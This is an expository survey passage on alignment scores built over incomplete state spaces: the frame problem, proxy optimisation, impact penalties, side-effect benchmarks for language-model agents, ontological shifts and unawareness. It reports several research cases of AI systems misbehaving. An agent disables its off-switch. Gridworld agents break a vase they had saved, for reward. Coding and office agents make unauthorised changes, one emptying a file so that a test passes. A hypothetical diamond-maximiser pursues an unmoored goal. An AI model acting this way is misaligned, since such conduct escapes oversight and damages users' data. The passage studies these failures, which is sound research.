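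Montes and Sierra write that the example "is not intended to be a reliable reflection of actual tax policy", and explain that they left out the agents' reasoning to keep the focus on the search. Their method allows agents with complex decision-making, and they expect the best norms to depend on how the agents reason. The omissions therefore matter only if someone applies the resulting tax rates to a real society.

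Even the direction of the error from omitting emigration is hard to guess. If the richest agents emigrate to escape the levy, the remaining agents are more alike in wealth, so the equality score might rise while the tax base shrinks. To include emigration, the modeller would need a variable for where each agent lives and a rule for who leaves at which tax rate. Adding the variable is simple, but the rule requires evidence about real taxpayers.

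### Stating what an action leaves unchanged

Researchers met a related difficulty when describing actions in formal logic. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named it the frame problem in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). To prove that one person could phone another, they had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number in the directory. Most actions leave most facts unchanged, but a logical proof can use this only if an axiom states it. With n actions and m facts that can change, one might need m × n such axioms, or 20,000 for 20 actions and 1,000 facts.

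The ramification problem concerns the indirect effects of actions. Carrying a suitcase to another room also moves everything in it, and it would be tedious to list each item's movement as a separate effect. The qualification problem concerns the conditions an action needs in order to work, since one can always think of another. Turning the key won't start a car if the battery is flat, the tank is empty or, in McCarthy's example, there is a potato in the exhaust pipe.

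The usual answer to the frame problem is to assume that facts persist by default. In 1991 Reiter, who had earlier named the closed-world assumption, published an influential version with one axiom per fact. A fact holds after an action if the action makes it true, or if it held before and the action does not make it false. This reduces 20,000 statements to 1,000. The approach is valid only if the modeller has listed every way each fact can change, so it amounts to a closed-world assumption about causes.

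A simulation makes the same assumption automatically, since a program that updates one variable leaves the others unchanged. The other two problems are also simple to handle in the tax society. When one agent pays tax, other agents may move up in the ranking, and the program handles this indirect effect by ranking everyone again. An agent avoids paying only if it is an evader and escapes detection, whereas real tax offices also deal with bankruptcies, court orders and wrong addresses.

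Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, call the avoidance of side effects a version of the frame problem, because an action can have many effects and nobody can write a penalty for each bad one. The two problems are alike in that there are too many effects to list. But solutions to the frame problem are compact ways of writing down what the modeller already knows, so they do not reveal effects the modeller is unaware of.

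### Optimising an incomplete score

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under certain conditions, omitting an attribute is very harmful even if the norm has no particular reason to affect it, because optimising the listed attributes uses up the omitted ones.

In this model, a state s is a list of L attributes that a person cares about, and the person's utility U increases with each of them. A state is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0. C also increases with every attribute, so raising one leaves less room to raise the others. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The person gives a robot a proxy, a score that increases with some of the attributes and ignores at least one. The robot then changes the state gradually, passing only through feasible states, and increases the proxy towards its highest feasible value.

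Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy because the other two are harder to measure. The table shows one possible course, with starting values of 1 and 7 chosen for illustration and a minimum of zero for every attribute.

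| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The robot helps at first because revenue and engagement were too low. Beyond the midpoint, it keeps taking resources from diversity and well-being, and utility falls below its starting level while the proxy is still rising.

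The general theorem concerns the set of states that are both feasible and at least as good as some utility level u. If this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every u, then changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than u. Optimising any incomplete proxy then eventually brings utility down to u or below, however low u is set, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, the loss is not guaranteed for at least one proxy.

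Diminishing returns are a typical reason the condition holds. As the system generates more revenue, each additional unit is worth less but still reduces diversity or well-being.

The result fails when trade-offs stay equally worthwhile however far the robot takes them. If utility is a + b and the constraint is a + b ≤ 10, the robot can increase a without limit and reduce b by the same amount, and utility stays at 10. The loss is also limited if the omitted attributes have a high minimum. In the table, the minimum is zero, so utility cannot fall below 14.14 along this course. If an omitted attribute does not compete with the listed ones for any resource, the robot gains nothing by reducing it. The theorem also applies only to optimisation that continues indefinitely, and a robot that stopped at the midpoint would only have increased utility.

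The theorem does not apply directly to the tax society, where the norms have limits, a path has ten steps and no value function can exceed 1. The fairness norms nevertheless harm law-abiding agents in a similar way. All the agents draw on one pool of wealth, and the score ignores how much of it the law-abiding ones have left. (Choosing the top-scoring norm from many candidates creates a separate statistical bias, even if the score omits nothing.)

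Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. In the first, the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its starting level, so any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in utility. In the second, the person watches the state and keeps replacing the proxy, each time listing the attributes that matter most at that moment. This guarantees improvement as long as the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for the person to react. Combining the two leads to the best feasible state.

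The interactive remedy requires the person to know all L attributes and how much each one matters, so it can handle an attribute missing from the score but not one the person has never thought of. The other remedy requires the robot to protect a set of attributes that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is presumably large and unknown.

### Penalties for impact

Between 2018 and 2020 several researchers tried to protect such unknown attributes by penalising an agent's impact on its surroundings in general. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the state after each action with a baseline state and subtract a penalty from the reward:

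$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here r is the reward for the task, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β is the weight of the penalty. A suitable β makes the agent walk around a vase, which takes little time, but lets it break eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

Their measure of deviation, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

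$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

R(x; y) is 1 if the agent can certainly get from x to y and 0 otherwise, and a discounted version also depends on how long it takes to get there. Suppose a room contains ten vases that can be broken but not repaired, and nothing else can change. There are 2^10 possible states. Breaking one vase puts half of them out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking two puts three quarters out of reach, and breaking all ten gives a penalty of about 0.999. The penalty grows with the damage, as Krakovna and colleagues intended, but the first vase adds 0.5 and the tenth adds only about 0.001.

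The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. Krakovna and colleagues tested several baselines in gridworlds, small simulated boards where an agent moves between squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the sushi off the belt, because letting the customer eat it is an irreversible change. In another, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase that is about to fall off a belt. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt so that it breaks.

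Comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step avoids both problems. With this stepwise baseline, relative reachability produced the desired behaviour in the sushi and vase worlds and in a third world, where the agent had to move a box without pushing it into a corner. However, Krakovna and colleagues chose β separately for each penalty and world by checking a hidden measure of the designer's true preferences. A designer could not tune the penalty in this way for a harm nobody had anticipated. The baseline can also hide harm. If a driver who does nothing would crash on a winding road, the penalty does not count coffee spilled in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

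Montes and Sierra's baseline for the tax society is a set of norms under which nothing changes. It avoids these complications only because the simulated economy does not change without norms. In a real economy, people earn, spend and inherit whether or not a new tax applies, so the starting state and the state without the tax soon differ.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace reachable states with achievable goals. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and the agent pays for any change in its ability to earn them:

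$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Q_i(s, a) is the most auxiliary reward i that the agent could collect after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The penalty covers gains as well as losses. If it covered only losses, an agent that expected its operators to switch it off could disable the switch without a penalty, because staying on increases the reward it can collect.

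The weight λ determines how cautious the agent is. In the gridworlds that end when the agent reaches its goal, finishing gives a reward of 1 but also ends every chance of earning auxiliary rewards, so the fraction equals 1 and the net reward is 1 - λ. With Turner and colleagues' default λ of 0.67, finishing still earns 0.33, but if λ is above 1, the agent never finishes.

Turner and colleagues found that as few as five random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent side effects, even though none of the rewards described the harm. They take this as evidence that an action that interferes with one goal usually interferes with many. The simplest version of the agent, which looked only one step ahead, still disabled its off-switch. In their explanatory example, the agent has two steps in which it can disable the switch. Disabling it at the first step changes the auxiliary value by only 1, because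 an agent that does nothing at that step can still disable the switch at the next. If disabling the switch were instead compared with being shut down, the difference would be 250 with the discount factor they used.

Exact relative reachability is hard to scale because it compares all pairs of states, which Krakovna and colleagues consider intractable for anything more complex than a gridworld. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test environment, with rules from Conway's Game of Life, and noted that both penalties needed more research before they could work in large, changing worlds. In 2020, Turner and colleagues reported that an agent in SafeLife avoided many side effects while preserving its ability to earn a single random reward. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method from auxiliary rewards to arbitrary scoring functions. The extended method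 adjusts λ during use to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, which presumably requires someone or something to recognise those outcomes.

Both penalties can detect a harm that no one has scored, which improves on writing a value function for each harm, but both still depend on the list of states. Relative reachability averages over S, so if the state has no variable for the vase, breaking it makes no state unreachable and incurs no penalty. The penalty also depends on how much detail the state records. If the state records only whether one vase is broken, breaking it removes half the reachable states. If it also records which of nine squares an intact vase stands on, and the agent can move the vase, breaking it removes nine tenths of them.

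The random auxiliary rewards in Turner and colleagues' experiments assign a number to each listed state, so they also give the same number to worlds that differ only in something unlisted. An unlisted effect changes this penalty only if it later changes what the agent can do in the listed world. Emigration, for instance, might affect the penalty by reducing tax revenue, but the death of an animal that no variable records probably would not affect it.

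### Side effects of language-model agents

Companies now offer agents that use large language models to send emails, edit files and run commands on real computers. Much of the 2026 research on these agents' side effects consists of benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with a fixed scoring method. The benchmarks usually define forbidden effects separately for each task instead of using a general penalty.

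*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents SABENCH, a benchmark of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the benchmark's designers list the changes that the user has authorised. Any other change counts as collateral damage:

$$CD = W \setminus (A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}})$$

W is the set of changes the agent made, and the two sets A contain the authorised changes and a few necessary bookkeeping ones. This applies the closed-world assumption to permissions, so any change in neither set A is forbidden. Nobody has to predict the possible harms, because an unforeseen change counts automatically as long as it passes through one of the three tools.

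Across 11 models, 15.2% of runs caused collateral damage, with rates ranging from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The paper also reports unauthorised changes in 12.8% of the runs that satisfied the user's goal, but this figure includes 45 tasks that have no goal conditions, so every run counts as satisfying the goal. In these tasks, the request is ambiguous, the agent should ask a question first, and any change counts as a violation. In the other 156 tasks, the figure is 4.1%. Which changes are permitted is also partly a matter of judgement, though human reviewers agreed with the benchmark on 72 of the 78 changes on which they reached a clear majority.

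*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests for specific harms in coding tasks. In one task, the agent has to write a script that appends one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. One agent avoided the duplication by emptying the source file, which the user had not asked it to change. The task's original test checks the merged file and passes, and only a second test reveals the loss.

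Those second tests are new value functions that a language model wrote after observing how agents behaved. For each original task, the model slightly changed the instructions, wrote a test for a particular harm and had an agent attempt the task. If no harm occurred or the agent failed the task, the model revised the instructions and the test, up to a total of five attempts. This is a practical way to find harms that nobody had scored in advance, although a model still has to identify them as harms.

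Four newer and stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed an average of 95.1% of the 150 tasks that Chen and colleagues selected, but only 37.0% without causing the harm that each task tests for. Every task had already led another agent to cause that harm, so these figures do not estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. Human reviewers also judged 4 of 25 sampled tasks invalid. However, each task tests for only one harm and examines only the final state, so the benchmark misses any other damage and anything the agent did and later undid.

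Other benchmarks give very different rates, largely because they draw the boundary in different places. *SNARE* (2026) reports unauthorised extra actions in 19.51% of harmless coding tasks and notes that tests of task completion count such runs as successes. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents deliberately vague instructions for managing computer infrastructure, and 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) uses 11 measures of boundary violations and attributes the differences between agents mainly to their tools rather than the underlying models. In its tests, combining permission rules with redesigned tools reduced misbehaviour by up to 52%.

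Stating an agent's permissions in a test can change the result. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave the coding agent Claude Code pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the instructions stated what it was allowed to do. It exceeded its authority in 17.1% of cases without the statement and in none with it. A test that lists every permission may therefore make an agent look safer than it would be with ordinary users, who rarely write such lists.

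A list of permissions also does not rule out authorised actions that do harm. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screen on hazards they can recognise only by combining two facts that are harmless on their own, in areas such as allergies, drug interactions and child safety. For example, a user may ask for a peanut dish for dinner when a guest has mentioned an allergy in a message available to the agent. The user has authorised the order, but it could harm the guest.

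## When the categories used to describe the world change

Adding states to a model does not always make it complete. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equality formula can score a state with a total of 99, even though no ten-round path reaches it. But if the designer discovers that player B is really two people who share the winnings, the state (x, y) cannot represent this fact, and the designer has to decide again what the two numbers describe.

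An ontology is the kinds of things and properties a model uses to describe the world, here players and their gains. An ontological shift is a change of ontology that leaves the old value function without a clear meaning. If the listed variables change, the function may return no result, or several results with no rule for choosing between them. Sierra and colleagues exclude such shifts by assuming a fixed ontology.

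### Four accounts and two people

An invented example shows how much can depend on the choice of categories. A payment platform scores its norms for equality with Montes and Sierra's formula, 1 - 2 × the Gini index, and treats each account as an agent. Four accounts hold 10, 10, 10 and 70. The Gini index adds up the differences between all ordered pairs of holdings and divides the sum by twice the squared number of agents times the average holding:

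$$G = \frac{6 \times 60}{2 \times 4^2 \times 25} = 0.45$$

The equality score is therefore 0.10. The designer then learns that the first three accounts belong to one person. The holdings are now 30 and 70, the Gini index is 0.20 and the score is 0.60. The score rose only because the designer changed what counts as an agent, since no money moved.

Part of the rise comes from the formula. With n agents, the Gini index cannot exceed (n - 1)/n, so the lowest possible score is -0.5 for four accounts but 0 for two people. When the formula is rescaled to run from -1 to 1 in both cases, the scores are -0.2 and 0.2.

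The shift can also reverse the verdict on a norm. Suppose a norm equalises the four accounts at 25 each.

| | Accounts | Score by account | People | Score by person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the norm | 10, 10, 10, 70 | 0.10 | 30, 70 | 0.60 |
| After the norm | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 1.00 | 75, 25 | 0.50 |

The norm achieves perfect equality when wealth is counted by account. When wealth is counted by person, however, the norm lowers the score because it makes the person who was poorer three times as rich as the other.

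Even when everyone agrees to count people, the formula can give more than one score. If the account with 70 belongs to a couple, splitting it equally gives holdings of 30, 35 and 35 and a score of 0.93, while treating the couple as one household gives 0.60 again. If the account belongs to a company, the formula gives no score until someone decides whose money it is. A program that still counts accounts will keep returning 0.10 without reporting any of these problems.

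### Translating a goal into a new model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) was an early attempt to solve the problem. It considers an artificial agent whose programmers have given it a utility function, which assigns a number to each state in the agent's model of the world. If the agent replaces that model with a more accurate one, it cannot evaluate the new states unless the utility function is translated to fit them.

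Defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, would avoid the problem, since these stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because the builders care about the agent's effects on its environment, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal.

Each model in the paper has a finite number of hidden states. At every step the agent takes an action x, the model moves to a new state with probabilities given by a matrix T^x, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state. The old and new models have the same possible actions and observations, which lets the method compare the two models.

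The method looks for a map φ that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states to which it corresponds:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(s')$$

To find φ, de Blanc also introduces a map in the other direction, here called ψ, and requires that each model can simulate the other. One can predict the result of an action in the new model directly. One can also translate the current state into the old model, make the prediction there and translate the result back. The two predictions should agree as closely as possible, and so should the predicted observations. A program therefore chooses φ and ψ to minimise

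$$\sum_x D\big(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi\big) + D\big(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi\big) + \sum_x D\big(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi\big) + D\big(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi\big)$$

The subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the old and new models, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. (The printed formula has one map too many in each observation term, which the sizes of the matrices do not allow. The version here follows de Blanc's description in words.)

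De Blanc tested the method on a corridor. The agent starts with a model in which the corridor has four places, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times. The best result matched the ends of the two corridors, and matched the new middle place to each of the two old inner places with a probability of about one half. The translated goal has a utility of 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, which is what most people would expect.

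This goal is easy to translate because the agent can see the right end in both models. If the goal had been to stand in the second place from the left, the same map would give the new middle place a utility of about 0.5. The averaging automatically gives half the utility to a place that is half like the old goal, but whether the place deserves that much depends on the designer's values.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to this class of models and is computationally intractable for large ones. He leaves open how to handle changes in the agent's sensors, differences in time-step size between the two models, and continuous states.

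A translation of this kind would probably preserve the old score for the four accounts. If the new model lists the owners as well as the balances, the natural map back to the old model drops the owners, and the score stays at 0.10. That score is correct if the designer cared about the accounts themselves, but if the accounts were only a stand-in for people, the translation preserves the designer's mistake.

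*What's a good ontology?* (2015), a blog post that discusses de Blanc's paper, examines when a model's answer stays the same as its number of variables changes. The equality score by account does badly on this test. If the owner of one of the accounts with 10 opens a second account and moves half the money into it, the score falls from 0.10 to -0.08, while the score by person does not change.

### Finding diamonds in a new physics

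The best-known illustration of the problem is an AI system meant to produce as much diamond as possible. In the version in *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), the programmers have an atomic model of physics. They label training examples by the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, and write a tool that finds the atoms in the system's model. The system then develops a nuclear model, whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool may find no carbon atoms in this model, so every outcome counts as containing zero diamond and the system is indifferent between them. Its choices then depend on the tiny probability that the world contains fundamental carbon atoms.

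A sensible system would conclude that a nucleus with six protons is a carbon atom. The ontology identification problem is to find a general method for drawing such conclusions. Soares suggests that a system might infer what its training labels refer to and reattach the labels whenever it finds a better model, but he considers the idea far from usable.

*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes the same difficulty in scoring an agent's results. To count the diamond in a simulated universe, the evaluator has to find the atoms in whatever representation the simulation uses. An accurate quantum model would contain something that corresponds to atoms, but the match might be convoluted and full of borderline cases. Soares calls de Blanc's work a preliminary examination of an open problem.

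Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, describes an imaginary agent that cannot abandon its old ontology. The agent aims to increase the amount of diamond in the universe and has unlimited computing power, but it can only consider universes made of classical atoms. When it observes quantum effects, its simplest available explanation is that a giant computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics. It would then try to increase the amount of diamond outside the supposed simulation. Its goal remains defined but no longer has anything to do with real diamonds. The platform that goes on counting accounts fails in the same way, though less severely.

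Arbital also argues that redrawing a category involves a value judgement. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. An agent that knows only about whole atoms has no reason to decide whether carbon-14 counts towards diamond. Once it learns about neutrons, any new definition of carbon determines whether carbon-14 counts. Similarly, redefining "person" in terms of parts of the brain and particular mental abilities would imply an answer about whether chimpanzees are people, since they have some of those parts and abilities but not all. Whether to count a couple as one household or two people is also a value judgement, and no extra information about the accounts would settle it.

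The article suggests that the system should ask its programmers in such cases, but notes that it must still be able to find them in the new model. If its old definition of a programmer referred to carbon atoms, it may fail to find them too.

A commenter on the article objects that the problem arises only because the example goal is diamond. The commenter argues that such a simple goal tempts people to define diamond directly in terms of a fixed model, which would not work for any realistic goal. A system that learned from its perceptions what "programmer" refers to could repeat that process after its model of physics changed. The commenter accepts that getting agents to care about things in the outside world is difficult, but thinks this is a strange way to describe the difficulty.

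The objection has some force for AI systems that learn their goals. It is little help to people who score norms, because they do what the commenter calls a dead end, with a designer choosing the variables and writing the formula by hand. Their advantage is that a person can notice the shift and rewrite the formula before anyone relies on the score.

### Values that refer to people's own models

In John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem*, the mismatch exists even if no model ever changes. People value things like trees, cars and the happiness of others. These are latent variables, which a person infers from observations using a model of the world. Yet people want these things to be real, not just to appear so. Someone who values other people's happiness, for example, wants their smiles to be genuine.

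Some latent variables may correspond to nothing in the world. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to actually be happy. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI system should do to help. Adopting the person's model would make the system's predictions worse, but a better model may not contain the variable that the person values. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, a person's latent variables correspond to, and what "correspond" means.

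Asking people what they prefer doesn't avoid this. In the essay, an AI system shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world includes a genocide in an obscure country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a similar one without the genocide. The system may learn that people prefer atrocities to stay out of the news. Asking people to rank actions instead requires them to predict the consequences, and some actions may not fit their model of the world at all, as genetic engineering might not have fitted a premodern one. People who look at the simulated outcomes of a norm face the same limit, because they can object only to what they recognise.

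The variables a designer chooses for an alignment score form a model that is separate from both the world and the models in people's heads. When members of a community say they value equality, they mean something in their own picture of their society, probably people and what they can afford. The designer replaces this with account balances. Discovering that one person owns three accounts reveals a mismatch that existed from the start.

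Wentworth doesn't think every human concept is like the concept of ghosts. Trees form a pattern that recurs in many places, and examining one tree gives information about others. Even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognise the pattern, because it helps make predictions.

### Concepts that survive a change of model

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) turns this idea into a theorem about when one agent's concept must be expressible in terms of another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each uses their own latent variable to explain the connection between the parts. The theorem gives the conditions under which Bob's variable determines Alice's, whatever variable Bob uses.

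Alice's variable Λ must satisfy two conditions. The first is mediation: once one knows Λ, neither part gives any further information about the other. The other is redundancy, meaning that either part alone is enough to work out Λ:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda), \qquad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

A natural latent is a variable that can be estimated from either of two parts of a system and that, once known, makes the parts nearly independent. Temperature is the standard example. Two well-separated chunks of gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, so measuring either one is enough to find it. Given the temperature, the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk provide almost no information about those in the other.

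Bob's variable also has to satisfy mediation, so it must account for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. That includes Alice's variable, because X₁ and X₂ each determine it, so Bob's variable must determine Alice's. Conversely, Bob may use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his explanation. Alice can be sure that her concept translates in both cases only if each part alone determines it, which is the redundancy condition.

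Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell prove that approximate versions give an approximate guarantee. In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, and records whether heads or tails is more common in the first batch. A person who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this result, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the result.

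Not every pair of observations has a natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be worked out from either observation and accounts for everything the two have in common. The two agents must also agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts. *Natural Latents* cites earlier evidence that different neural networks develop similar internal representations, but its own results are mathematical and do not show that any particular human value refers to a natural latent.

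The owner of several accounts might qualify. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the payment histories of two accounts with the same owner. If either history alone identifies the owner, and the histories have nothing else in common, then any model that fully explains the connection between them must contain the owner in some form. Both conditions would be weaker if spouses used each other's accounts.

Even then, the theorem would only show that the designer can find the owners in the new model, not whether equality should apply to owners. Even if accounts, people and households were all perfectly translatable, the scores would still range from 0.10 to 0.93. Natural latents could solve the problem of a value referring to something that has become hard to find, as in the diamond example, but they can't determine which concept the value was supposed to refer to.

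### Letting people attach the value again

In another approach, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) expect the meaning of a value to change and leave the revision to people. Their paper, *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, represents a value as a branching diagram, with an abstract label such as "fairness" at the top, more specific ideas of fairness below it, and properties that a program can check in a given state of the world at the bottom. Only these properties enter a calculation. Each entry in the diagram also has a number for its importance, and a general idea's importance is an average of the importance of the entries directly below it.

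The main example is uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks among people one knows. In a community of single mothers, fairness meant a balance of give and take, because the members wanted to keep out people who asked for help and never offered any. A community that supported older people rejected this definition because its older members mostly needed help and did not volunteer. There, fairness came to mean that the volunteers share the work evenly. The designers added the new meaning to the diagram next to the old one. They kept "Fairness" at the top and decided through discussions with the users which properties belonged under it.

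More than one property can measure even a single specific idea. Osman and d'Inverno propose two for the balance of give and take. One compares a member's requests for help with the number of times the member offered it, and the other compares them with the number of those offers that were accepted. A member who has made five requests and ten offers, two of which were accepted, looks generous by the first property and greedy by the second.

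Montes and Sierra similarly treat values as abstract until a designer chooses a value function for a particular context. The diagram adds a record of the alternatives, so a community can see which meanings others have used and argue about them. In both cases people decide what the values mean, whereas de Blanc gives this task to an optimisation program and Soares hopes the AI system itself can do it.

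The two communities probably didn't need new variables. A log of who asked, who offered and who helped is enough to check either idea of fairness, so they could keep the old state and change only the formula. In the account example, the formula can stay the same, but the state needs a new variable for ownership. The diagram can store a property that refers to owners, but a program can check that property only if the state records who the owners are. Someone also has to notice that the old property no longer fits. In the uHelp case, the users pointed this out, but the account holders in the invented example might never see the score or learn that it counts one of them three times.

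### What happens to the old scores

Scores from before the shift cannot be compared with scores from the new model. This mistake is especially easy to make when calculating relative alignment. With people as the agents in both calculations, the equalising norm lowers equality by 0.10. But if the designer takes the score without any norm from before the shift (0.10, by account) and the score with the norm from after it (0.50, by person), the norm appears to raise equality by 0.40.

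Methods for carrying a value over to a new model treat the old scores differently. De Blanc's method gives each new state a score based on the old value function, but the designer still has to average those scores over the paths of the new model. If all the old variables are natural latents, the designer can recover their values from the new model, at least approximately, and apply the old formula to them. When people choose a new property, as in uHelp, the old scores don't measure it, so people have to score every norm again.

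Recalculating is easy if the designer has saved the simulated states and the new categories group the old ones together. Anyone can compute the score by person from the four balances and a list of owners, but not from the old score of 0.10 alone. A person's total of 30 is also not enough to recover the balances of three accounts. Saving full states in the most detailed categories available is therefore safer than saving only the scores.

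Saved states are not enough if the norm uses the old categories. A tax on holdings above 25 applies to only the largest of the four accounts if each account is counted separately, but it applies to both people if the law means a person's total holdings. The designer then has to restate both the norm and the value, and run the simulation again from the beginning with the new norm.

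## Formal models that allow for unknown states

A designer who suspects that a list of states is incomplete could add a state called "something else" and give it a probability of 2%. The alignment formula then needs a score for that state, but Montes and Sierra's equality function calculates scores from everyone's holdings, which are unspecified in "something else". Entering 0 as a neutral score would still be a guess about how unequal the unknown outcome would be, because 0 is the score of a society with a Gini index of 0.5. Simulated paths also can't continue past that state, since nobody can say which actions are possible in it or what a tax would do there.

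Statistical methods can sometimes estimate the probability of meeting a state the model does not list. Deciding how valuable such a state is, or how to revise the model after meeting it, is harder. Economists and computer scientists have developed formal tools for parts of both problems.

### Small worlds and the grand world

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage distinguished between the small world in which a person makes a decision and the grand world, which includes every detail that could matter. Each state of the small world is a set of grand-world states that the person chooses not to tell apart. In his best-known example, someone making an omelette has broken five good eggs into a bowl and wonders whether to add a sixth. This decision needs only two states, because the sixth egg is either good or rotten. Savage thought it impossible to plan for the whole grand world, but he admitted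 he had no workable test of whether a given small world was good enough.

Every grand-world state belongs to some small-world state, so a small world can be crude but has no gaps. Some omissions from an alignment model look harmless because they leave no gap either. A person with a hidden €50,000 loan still falls into the payday model's €2,600 state and gets a score, although it may be wrong. Other omissions do leave a gap. In the untaxed prisoner's dilemma, both players' totals are always multiples of 3, so if a relative gives player A a present of 1, the model has no state for the result. Adding a "something else" state closes the gap, but the value function cannot score that state.

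### Why ordinary state spaces have no room for unawareness

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, asked whether a standard state-space model can represent an agent who has failed to think of something. Their example is a person who signs a contract for a new house without foreseeing that city regulations might rule out the planned driveway. This person doesn't know that the city will forbid the driveway, and they don't know that they don't know it, because the idea has never crossed their mind.

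In a standard model, an event is a set of states, and an agent knows an event if it holds in every state the agent considers possible. Dekel and colleagues propose three axioms for unawareness:

- Plausibility: an agent who is unaware of an event does not know that it is true, and does not know that they do not know it.
- KU introspection: an agent never knows that they are unaware of a particular event. They may know that they have missed something, but not what it is.
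- AU introspection: an agent who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Standard models also assume that an agent knows anything that is true in every state. Together with the axioms, this implies that no agent is ever unaware of anything. Write K(E) for the states in which the agent knows E, U(E) for those in which the agent is unaware of E, ¬ for "not", and Ω for the set of all states. Then

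$$U(E) \subseteq U(U(E)) \subseteq \neg K\,\neg K\,U(E) = \neg K(\Omega)$$

Under AU introspection, an agent who is unaware of E is also unaware of that unawareness. Plausibility then implies that the agent does not know the event "the agent does not know that they are unaware of E". Under KU introspection, this event is true in every state, so it is the same event as Ω. Anyone unaware of the driveway rule therefore fails to know something that is true in every state, which the standard model does not allow.

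A weaker assumption about knowledge does not help much. Dekel and colleagues prove that even if agents only have to know obvious truths about things they are aware of (for example, that if it rains, it rains), an agent who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

An example based on Sherlock Holmes shows how a promising model fails. A dog barks if a human intruder comes, and a cat howls if a strange dog comes. On a quiet night, Holmes concludes that nobody came, while Watson still thinks that a human intruder, a strange dog or nobody may have come. Watson doesn't know that there was a human intruder, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know, so he seems unaware of the possibility. But this happens only on quiet nights, so in the model "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" is the same set of states as "nobody came". Since Watson is aware that nobody may have come,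 the model also makes him aware that he may be unaware of a human intruder, which is the possibility he is supposed to have overlooked.

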